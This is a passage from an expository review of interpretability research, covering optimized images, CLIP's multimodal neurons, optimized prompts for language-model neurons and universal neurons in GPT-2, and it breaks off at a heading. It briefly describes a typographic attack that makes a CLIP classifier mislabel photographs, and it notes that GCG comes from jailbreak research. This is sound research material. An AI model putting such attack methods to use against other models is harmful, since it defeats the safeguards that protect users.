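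At each layer, an image produces a long list of numbers, one for every channel at every position. The first convolution alone produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816. To compare two such lists, Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank in its own list. If no two numbers in a list are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the length of the lists and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Suppose a photograph gives four units the activations (8, 5, 3, 1) and an optimized image gives them (90, 20, 40, 2). Only the second and third units swap ranks, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The optimized image activates every unit more strongly, but this makes no difference to ρ. That suits the purpose, since optimized images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do.

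A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues therefore averaged three kinds of comparison:

- r_same: two photographs from the same category, such as two cats
- r_diff: two photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an airliner
- r_opt: a photograph and an optimized image for the same category

They placed the third on a scale set by the other two:

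score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means the optimized cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an airliner does. With made-up values of 0.5 for r_same, 0.3 for r_diff and 0.35 for r_opt, the score is 0.25. The researchers estimated that a full comparison of the validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used only ten categories and a sample of the pairs.

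### Close to zero for two thirds of the layers

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to optimized images of cats than to images of pizzas or flowers. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result.

The late rise is weak evidence for the method. The search maximizes a unit in the last layer, so the activations have to become cat-like by the end, whatever the image looks like. The unreadable noise that a classifier labels "bell pepper" would presumably show a late rise too. Geirhos and colleagues caution that even similar activations in the late layers may arise in different ways.

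They are also relaxed about the earliest layers, where an optimized image could have unusual edges or colours and still be a good picture of a cat. They worry more about the middle layers, where, according to *Feature Visualization*, units respond to parts of objects. If an optimized image of a cat doesn't activate the units that real ears and paws activate, it doesn't show how the network recognizes cats.

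An anonymous reviewer asked whether the optimized images failed only because they aren't ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis, taking the two baselines once from ImageNet-V2, which has the same categories but lowers the accuracy of standard classifiers by roughly 10 to 15%, and once from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet categories. In both collections, photographs of the same category still resembled one another far more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimized images might still be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. That would explain why the network treats them differently from photographs, but the difference would still count against the method.

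Image layout may affect the correlation more than the control suggests, because the correlation compares each channel at the same position in both images. Photographs of one category often have the object near the middle, whereas optimized images tend to repeat a pattern across the whole frame. An optimized image could therefore activate all the expected ear and paw detectors but get a low score because they are active in the wrong places. Later layers have coarser grids, so part of the rise could occur because position matters less there. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the result depends on layout.

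The scale also exaggerates small differences where the two baselines are close together. If r_same is 0.32 and r_diff is 0.30, a change of 0.01 in r_opt moves the score by half its range. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. This helps, but the smoothing makes it uncertain at exactly which layer the score starts to rise. Lucent also ran for 512 steps, a fifth of the number in the 2017 recipe. None of this seems likely to turn a score near 0 into one near 1 across most of a network, but the true scores could be low rather than zero.

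### What a failure means for the early detectors

Geirhos and colleagues applied their check to "cat" and "airliner" units at the end of the network, not to the much earlier detectors central to the argument for stable features. Only a few layers lie between the pixels and curve detector 3b:379, so optimized and photographed curves have fewer layers in which to be processed differently. One could adapt the check by using photographs that strongly activate 3b:379 as the "same category" and random photographs as the "different category", then comparing activations in the layers before mixed3b. For now, the evidence that 3b:379 treats real curves as it treats optimized ones comes mainly from tests that don't use the optimized image.

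An image can also fail the check and still be informative. The drawn curves that activated 3b:379 so strongly might well get a low score in the early layers, yet they were some of the best evidence about the unit. Hubel and Wiesel's edges weren't natural scenes either. An unnatural image can show that something is *sufficient* to activate a unit, but not that the same thing activates the unit in photographs. A failed check undermines only the second claim.

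The result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a class unit's optimized image as a summary of what the network looks for in real images of that class. For curve detectors, it is a reason to want the other tests, which Olah and colleagues had already carried out.

### Images that pass

*Feature Accentuation* reran the check on a larger scale, with 50 ImageNet categories and Pearson instead of Spearman correlation. Through most of the network, ordinary optimized images again correlated much less with photographs of their category than the photographs did with one another. The rerun isn't fully independent because its code extends Lucent, and a quirk of that library could affect both results.

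The rerun's main purpose was to test images that start from a photograph and stay close to it in an early layer. The researchers made 1,751 of these at each of five strengths of the constraint, λ, and left out each image's correlation with its own starting photograph, which would have been trivially high. At moderate strengths, the images matched other photographs of their category even better than those photographs matched one another, so the researchers call them "super-natural". Without the constraint (λ = 0), the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations despite starting from photographs. A very strong constraint kept the early layers natural but lowered the scores in the later ones.

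This shows that activation maximization can produce images that the network processes much like natural ones. However, part of this success comes from the method's design. A photograph of a cat already passes the check, the constraint preserves its early activations, and the search then strengthens whatever raises the "cat" score.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that an image explains a unit well, as Geirhos and colleagues illustrate. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A lifelike picture of a cow on grass would pass but still mislead the viewer about the unit. A strange image of nothing but grass texture might fail, although it would explain the unit better.

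Evidence from newer networks is less direct. Görgün and colleagues tested whether networks correctly classify the pictures optimized for their own classes. With the 2017 method, ResNet50 assigned only 21% of its pictures to the intended class, compared with 60% for ConvNeXt and 17% for the transformer ViT-L/32. Because ResNet50 misclassified most of its pictures, their similarity to photographs of the intended class may not rise in its last layers as it did in InceptionV1.

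Görgün and colleagues also mapped ResNet50's activations just before the output for images of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, while the images from the 2017 method all fell at a single point away from those clusters. Such a map distorts distances, and these results too may partly reflect the group's own implementation of the 2017 method.

The VITAL paper's own images landed in the right clusters, as expected from a method that matches the activations of real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this check for every new visualization method, but it is less informative for a method that already optimizes for something similar.

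### Predicting a unit from its two extremes

A better optimizer might fix the problems the check revealed, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from a perfect one, which always finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations.

Let f(x) be a unit's activation for the input x, with both the activation and every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Perfect feature visualization supplies two images and two numbers:

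Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A decoder D is any rule for turning these four items into a prediction of f(x) for every input x. The rule could be a formula or the judgment of a person looking at the images. Its error is the largest difference between the predicted and true values over all inputs, written ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞. On this definition, someone understands the unit to the extent that they can predict its output.

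One decoder ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. It can never be wrong by more than half the range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The main theorem is that no decoder is guaranteed an error below half the function's range, even for quite restricted families of functions. For any decoder and any function f in such a family, the family also contains a function f′ with the same two extreme inputs and the same two extreme values, for which the decoder's error is at least that large.

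Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a decoder receives the same information about both and has to make the same prediction. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 for each function, and any other prediction gives a larger error for one of them. The decoder can't determine whether f(0.5) is closer to the minimum or the maximum. If x were the amount of fur in an image, f₁ would be 0 for any image less than half covered in fur, f₂ would already be 1 at half coverage, and both would have the same optimized image.

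f₁ is 0 at many points, so its minimum isn't unique. But if the flat parts of both functions rise by 0.01, the extremes become unique and the functions still differ by 0.98 in the middle.

Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of assumptions about f, asking each time whether the extremes guarantee a good prediction:

| What we know about f | Can we predict f(x), exactly or closely? | Can we tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
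|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
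| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The limit on the rate of change helps because f₁ and f₂ both climb from 0 to 1 in half the available distance, which requires a slope of 2. If the slope never exceeds 1, both are ruled out, and only the straight line f(x) = x connects the two extremes. Unfortunately, a realistic limit L would be large, as the curve detectors' fragile responses to drawn curves suggest.

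Convex functions are a partial exception. Convexity rules out f₂, which bulges above the straight line between its endpoints, but it allows both f₁ and the line itself. These differ by 0.5 at the midpoint, so the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The result for affine functions depends on which inputs the search may use. With two pixels between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ share a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer could restore the guarantee in this case. The fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used restores it, because the optimized image then gives the filter up to its scale, and the maximum and minimum activations give the scale and offset. The image and these two activations therefore fully determine the function that a first-layer unit computes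 before its ReLU.

### A guarantee about the worst case

The theorem establishes that some function with the same extremes will defeat the decoder, but not how often training produces such a function. The table's row on neural networks includes trained networks only in a weak sense, because the proof constructs a training set for which f₁ or f₂ would be the best possible fit. The proof doesn't cover ImageNet or the units that training on ImageNet typically produces.

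Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training could never find. This is fair, since f₁ needs one ReLU and f₂ needs two. They leave open how often such cases occur, because answering this would require knowing what kinds of functions training on realistic data tends to produce.

In experiments, human participants beat chance on randomly chosen InceptionV1 channels, although under the theorem no decoder is guaranteed to. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer's guesses can happen to suit a particular unit. For every unit where the guesses work, one can construct another where they fail, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

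Still, people would hardly beat chance on random channels if the two kinds were equally common in real networks. Favourable units seem common enough for optimized images to help, at least with photographs from the ends of a unit's range. But accuracy with less extreme photographs fell almost to chance in the two ResNets that researchers tested, and f₁ and f₂ also agree at the ends and differ in between. The theorem's simple counterexample may therefore resemble real units more than one would expect of a worst case.

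Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem also extends to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten inputs and behave differently close by. More generally, two sufficiently large networks can agree on any finite set of images and differ on others, so by this standard no finite number of measurements guarantees anything about an arbitrary network. Optimized images are a special case because they measure a unit only near its maximum. A hundred more searches for the maximum would not separate f₁ from f₂, but a single observation at x = 0.5 would. Sampling photographs at every level of activation, as researchers did for 3b:379, supplies the missing observations. Inspecting the weights also helps by narrowing down which function the unit could compute.

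The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units from earlier experiments that had measured how well people understood each one. For each unit, they ran the search for 512 steps from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most, and measured the angle between successive gradients, which would be zero if the unit were linear.

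Units with smaller angles at the very start of the search were easier for people to understand (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship weakened as Geirhos and colleagues included more steps, and a second measure, the search path's distance from a straight line, showed no relationship with ease of understanding (ρ = 0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends on which part of the search they measure.

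### Exploration, with other evidence

Geirhos and colleagues consider optimized images useful for analysing a network's internal representations and, despite their paper's title, don't advise researchers to abandon them. In their conference poster, they recommend the images for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. In the paper, they add that researchers should always combine the images with other methods, including real examples, and warn that even this combination can fail.

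*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses optimized and real images together to study concept activation vectors, which are directions learned from labelled images to represent a concept such as "boat" or "horse". It applies the 2017 method to optimize images whose activations point along each direction, and compares them with real images typical of that direction. The two kinds of image show consistent patterns. This makes it less likely that the patterns are artifacts of the optimizer, but both kinds of image show only strong matches to the direction.

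## Optimizing inputs for neurons in CLIP and in language models

InceptionV1's dog-head unit responds to heads facing either way, and both views look like dogs. Some units in CLIP respond to things that are related in meaning but look hardly anything alike. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Training on image-caption pairs from the internet makes the two vectors similar when the image and caption belong together.

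*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the last convolutional layer of the vision side in four CLIP models. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues call the CLIP units "multimodal neurons", after cells in the human brain that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

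### What CLIP adds to the evidence from InceptionV1

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable so far. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Their first survey of the layer relied on three kinds of evidence that show only strong responses: optimized images, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images.

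The researchers also repeated the blind labelling test from the curve detectors on a few neurons. The test of a Donald Trump neuron used about 650 images. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, while people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly. Closeness to Trump describes what the neuron responds to across most of that range.

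A neuron for East Africa was less stable across activation strengths. It responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. An image optimized to maximize the neuron's activation would tend to show the rarer flags and country names.

Every CLIP model the group examined has a Trump neuron and an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom, and in those models a Europe neuron seems to respond to it instead. The concepts that get their own neuron therefore vary between networks, as they did for the small groups of units that Li and colleagues matched in AlexNet.

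The best evidence that this sensitivity to words matters comes from the network's mistakes. Goh and colleagues found that a neuron for waste containers also responds to the words "trash" and "garbage". When they wrote "trash" eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7.6% of the pixels on average, a classifier built on CLIP labelled 95.4% of the photographs "waste container". A similar attack, based on a piggy-bank neuron that responds to dollar signs, worked on 36.4% of the photographs. In both cases, a description of a neuron predicted an odd error in the network's output. Nobody switched the neurons off to check that they caused the errors, so other neurons that respond to the same text may have contributed.

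CLIP also makes "polysemantic" harder to define. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except that their written forms begin with "Phil". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls such neurons "conjoined" and leaves open whether the overlaps are coincidences.

### Optimizing one facet at a time

A single optimized image suits these neurons badly, because it tends either to show one kind of input or to mix several into nonsense. Goh and colleagues therefore let the researcher choose a theme, such as faces, text or indoor scenes. They train a simple linear classifier on an early layer to tell images with that theme from ordinary ones, which gives a list of weights w. If g(x) is the list of early activations and f computes the neuron's activation from them, the search maximizes

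f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of g(x) ⊙ ∇f estimates how much one early unit contributes to the neuron's response, and w rewards the contributions that are typical of the theme. Rewarding wᵀg(x) alone would add faces to the picture whether or not they affected the neuron. With the gradient included, an early unit that has no influence on the neuron earns nothing.

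The researcher still chooses the theme, so a face in the "face" picture isn't evidence that the neuron prefers faces. Comparing neurons is more informative, as it was with the shared settings of the 2017 recipe. With the same face theme, the pictures for some emotion neurons show smiles, and those for others show crying or wide-eyed shock.

Goh and colleagues also searched for captions by choosing one neuron on the vision side and changing a text step by step to match it more closely. For a "shocked" neuron, the search found "omg!" and the string "ftheshockedcofphie". The examples are a selection from 28 results, and even these are only half readable.

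### Why text has no small steps

Activation maximization changes an image in small steps. A green pixel can gradually become red, but *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that there is no gradual path from the word "green" to the word "red".

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector, and computes with that. Vectors do allow small steps, so one could run gradient ascent on them. The trouble is that the result may not correspond to any text. Suppose that a vocabulary has three tokens with made-up embeddings, and that a neuron's activation is the product of the two coordinates:

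| Token | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 2) | 2 |
| dog | (1, 3) | 3 |
| car | (3, 0) | 0 |

An unrestricted search can increase both coordinates, and the activation, without bound. Restricting it to blends of the three tokens doesn't solve the problem. A blend of three quarters "dog" and one quarter "car" is (1.5, 2.25), with an activation of 3.375, which is higher than any real token's.

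Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, freely optimized input vectors for a small model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) nonetheless optimizes vectors directly, for neurons of the language model BERT. This keeps the search simple, but someone still has to relate the final vectors to words.

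Text also lacks a simple counterpart of the Fourier coordinates that helped make InceptionV1's pictures legible. Those coordinates work because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so coarse waves capture most of the image. Neighbouring words needn't resemble each other, and a sentence has no obvious coarse version to start from.

### Turning the choice of word into probabilities

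Poerner and colleagues kept the gradient and relaxed the choice of word. For each position in a five-word phrase, their best method works like this:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a score, and turn the scores into probabilities q with a softmax.
2. Add random noise γ to the logarithms, divide by a "temperature" τ, and apply the softmax again: p = softmax((log q + γ)/τ).
3. Feed the network the average of all word embeddings, weighted by p, and change the scores by gradient ascent.
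4. Lower τ little by little until nearly all the weight is on one word.

The noise is γ = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the largest entry of p is then the same as drawing a word at random according to q. The method is called Gumbel-softmax because this noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Lowering the temperature τ sharpens the choice. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay as they are at τ = 1 and become about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1.

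Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a network trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half of the network predicts words and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The method activated the target neurons significantly more than the best phrases from the captions did, while simpler relaxations without the noise activated them less than those phrases did.

In two of the results, optimization revealed something the captions did not. The caption phrase that most activated a neuron for the word "race" was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing. The optimized phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", shows that motorbikes matter too. The best captions for the visual half also contained words such as "a" and "and", which the optimized phrases rarely did. Captions include those words for grammatical reasons, much as photographs of birds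 include branches, so here optimization did separate what activates the neurons from what merely occurs alongside it.

The method didn't work reliably on BERT, a much more complex model that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler began each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but they couldn't consistently get back even to the starting activation.

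They found two likely reasons by letting the search change just one word. In one case, "hands" was the best word, but it had a very low weight in the blend. As the temperature fell, the search ruled it out and was left choosing among three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. In another case, the best word was "for", but the words closest to it in embedding space activated the neuron much less, and a gradient is of little help in finding such an isolated peak. The code was probably sound, since the same technique did comparatively well at recovering a sentence from a whole layer's activations, especially in early layers.

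### Scoring swaps with the gradient

The other approach never leaves real text. It starts from a prompt, asks which single token would be worth replacing, and uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. If e_old is the current embedding at some position and g is the gradient of the activation there, then swapping in another token changes the activation by roughly

g · (e_new − e_old).

One backward pass through the model gives g for every position, and multiplying it by all the embeddings scores every possible swap. In the three-token example, the product of the coordinates has the gradient (2, 1) at "cat":

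| Swap | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| cat → dog | (2, 1) · (0, 1) = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| cat → car | (2, 1) · (2, −2) = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The estimate ranks "car" first, but that swap would reduce the activation to zero. The estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at the same rate, and a jump to another token is usually too long for that assumption to hold. Practical methods therefore run the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps and keep the best one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from research on prompts that make language models produce objectionable text, works this way.

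Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the shortlist on 50 features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Among the swaps GCG sampled, those the gradient ranked high were hardly more likely to help than those ranked lower, although they did include a disproportionate share of the very large improvements.

### Activation against fluency

GCG's prompts are usually gibberish. In Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, the remedy is a penalty on improbable text. For a prompt t, the search maximizes

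L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · (average surprise per token),

where f is the neuron's activation and the surprise of a token is −log of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens. Nobody knows in advance which λ will give readable text for a given neuron, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), tries eight at once:

1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
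2. For each prompt, it uses the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at every position, and makes 32 variants with one swap each.
3. It runs the model on all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each λ.
4. It repeats this 300 times. Every 30 rounds it throws away all prompts but one and continues from that one, to get away from local maxima.

These are some of the results for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, so a lower value means more natural text:

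| Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 57 | KESTON has not escaped entirely un |
| 5.11 | 106 | MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un |
| 6.00 | 642 | TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un |
| 6.78 | 14,559 | WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un |

The neuron may respond to the beginning of a word like "unscathed". But all four prompts come from one run, in which new prompts are derived from earlier ones, so the ending they share may be inherited. The shared ending is therefore weaker evidence than a detail that recurs in separately optimized images.

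Separate runs gave much less consistent results than they usually do for images. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10, and the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The pooled runs showed that the neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" also activate it strongly. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 fit this description, but many unrelated prompts also produce activations below 5. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most had no clear theme.

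Whether optimized prompts activate a direction more strongly than real text depends on how natural the prompts have to be. For random directions in Pythia's activation space, unrestricted EPO reached higher values than the best passages among 100 million tokens of training text. When Thompson and colleagues counted only prompts within the normal range of surprise, the real passages did slightly better. The language model that scores fluency is also a learned prior. In these experiments that model was Pythia itself, so a phrase may appear in a prompt partly because Pythia assigns it a high probability.

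### Later searches on sparse-autoencoder features

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on 205 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. It also introduced two variants meant to escape local maxima. One periodically uses GPT-4o to suggest new versions of the prompts, and the other keeps the most activating tokens and has a second model rewrite the rest. Each of the three versions activated about 95% or more of the features more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus did. The comparison allows fairly strange text, with an average surprise of up to 9, or a perplexity of about 8,100.

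Some of the prompts showed that a feature's description was mistaken. For one feature, the top corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. For another, the published automatic description was misleading, and the feature turned out to respond mostly to the number "1". Given that description and the top examples, GPT-4o failed to write a text that strongly activated the feature.

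Cardoso and colleagues combined the two kinds of search in a method called ADAPT. It first builds several groups of prompts by adding likely tokens, then improves each group by swapping tokens. It keeps the groups separate so that one early success doesn't crowd out the others. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT beat GCG in 70% of cases and EPO in 79%.

GCG also beat EPO more often than not in this test, whereas EPO won 92% of the time in the test by Graham and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the tests' rules. Graham and colleagues counted only outputs within their fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency and let GCG take the best of six independent prompts.

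Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency helps at all. Adding the penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and three raters found the prompts no easier to interpret. Even without the penalty, prompts that activated a feature more than any corpus example did were mostly readable. But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top examples, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known pattern. Nobody in these studies tested the harder task of interpreting a feature from the prompt alone.

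The results still depend heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in the corpus.

### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

Top examples from real text can also mislead, because each dataset can suggest a clear but different meaning for the same neuron. The main example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. In those from a collection of novels, characters were taking documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

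The group repeated the exercise on four collections, using 25 random neurons and 33 random directions. Annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list contained top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

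Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Sentences on similar subjects have similar vectors, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection are therefore often close together and share a subject. That subject describes one part of the collection and may have little to do with the direction. The annotators' readiness to see patterns added to the effect.

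Some directions are not illusions. The frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce. The study used one vector per sentence from an unmodified BERT, so it is unclear how severe the problem is for other models or for directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. The practical advice is to repeat a test on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less vulnerable to this problem because it studies neurons tied to one next word and draws its examples from a varied collection. It acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum only in one kind of text, and leaves weaker activations to later work.

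Optimized prompts don't depend on one collection of text, but they might not expose the illusion. If neuron 221 has no single meaning, a search will still return some text that activates it strongly, and a reader may well find a pattern in that text.

### Why dataset examples and interventions are more common

Most researchers who study language models use dataset examples, in large part because collecting them takes less compute. A single pass through a corpus records the top examples for thousands of features at once, while optimization has to be run separately for each feature. ADAPT and the methods it was compared with take about 80 seconds per feature on one GPU, or roughly 93 days for 100,000 features. Dataset examples are also already readable, and they include weak and medium activations as well as strong ones. Optimization makes more sense for a single feature with rare triggers,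 such as the misspelling "exmaple", which might take a very large corpus to find.

Neither kind of example shows what a model does with an active feature. Researchers test this by changing the activation and observing the output. Goh and colleagues raised the activations of individual CLIP neurons on a blank image and confirmed that the image then matched the corresponding emotion word more closely. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer pretrained only on text contains neurons that respond to particular image content, and that changing their activations could remove concepts from the model's captions. Such a test can fail even when the examples look convincing. For instance, a caption might still mention a dog after a neuron that responds to dogs is silenced.

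## Whether features recur in language models

If language models share features, what researchers learn from one model will help them with the next. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe the best case in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* as a periodic table of circuits that researchers could consult when interpreting a new model. If every model has its own features, detailed manual work on any one model is worth much less. Some researchers also hope for a complete list of a model's features, which would let them check, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope assumes there is a single correct way to divide a model into features.

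### The argument from image networks

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors give some reason to expect recurring features in language models. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Separately trained image networks learn some of the same features.
2. They do so because those features are useful for the data, and training tends to find what is useful. Nothing in this explanation is specific to images.
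3. Language models also learn by gradient descent, from text with a great deal of common structure.
4. So separately trained language models should learn some of the same features too.

The first premise is true but modest. Li and colleagues found matches for most units in the first two layers of their image networks, but for far fewer in the later layers. The second premise is harder to assess, because image networks have properties that make features more likely to recur and the recurrence easier to notice.

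Convolutional networks share weights across positions but not across orientations. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so a network has to learn a separate detector for each range of angles. These detectors form tidy families that researchers can easily recognize in another network. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text, but language has nothing quite like rotation, so no simple operation turns a detector for legal citations into one for French.

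Transformers also give less special status to single neurons. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Suppose that someone rotates this vector, r, with a matrix Q and replaces each layer's input weights W with WQᵀ. Then

(WQᵀ)(Qr) = Wr,

so the layer receives the same input as before. With a matching change to the weights that write to the stream, the whole model behaves as it did, leaving aside some details of normalization. Two models could therefore represent exactly the same things and not agree on a single coordinate of the residual stream. The neurons inside the feed-forward layers are different. Each has its own nonlinear function, like the neurons of InceptionV1, so it makes sense to compare them one by one.

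### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared feed-forward neurons in five versions of GPT-2 medium that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They chose these favorable conditions because they expected larger changes to a model to leave fewer neurons in common.

They ran 100 million tokens through the models and looked for each neuron's most highly correlated partner in each of the other four. A search among 98,304 candidates will turn up some correlation by chance, so they repeated it after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. For neuron i, the "excess correlation" is

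ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

If a neuron's best partners correlate with it at 0.75 on average and the best mixtures at 0.2, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal, but noted that this cutoff is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

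These neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, to medical text, or to places in Canada or Japan. Universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. Each also tends to have a close partner in every other model. The strength of the match differs by only about 0.1 on average between the best-matching model and the worst.

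GPT-2 small has a larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, which fits Dravid and colleagues' finding that the matched share shrinks as networks grow. But Pythia-160M, which is nearly as small as GPT-2 small, has no larger a share than GPT-2 medium, so size can't fully explain the difference.

The models are more alike in how their neurons affect the output. Some neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities become steadily more common, until near the end, where neurons that lower them are more common. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five versions, and largely the same one in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. So layers at similar depths affect the output in similar ways in different models,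 even though nearly all individual neurons lack a close counterpart.

### Matching learned features between two models

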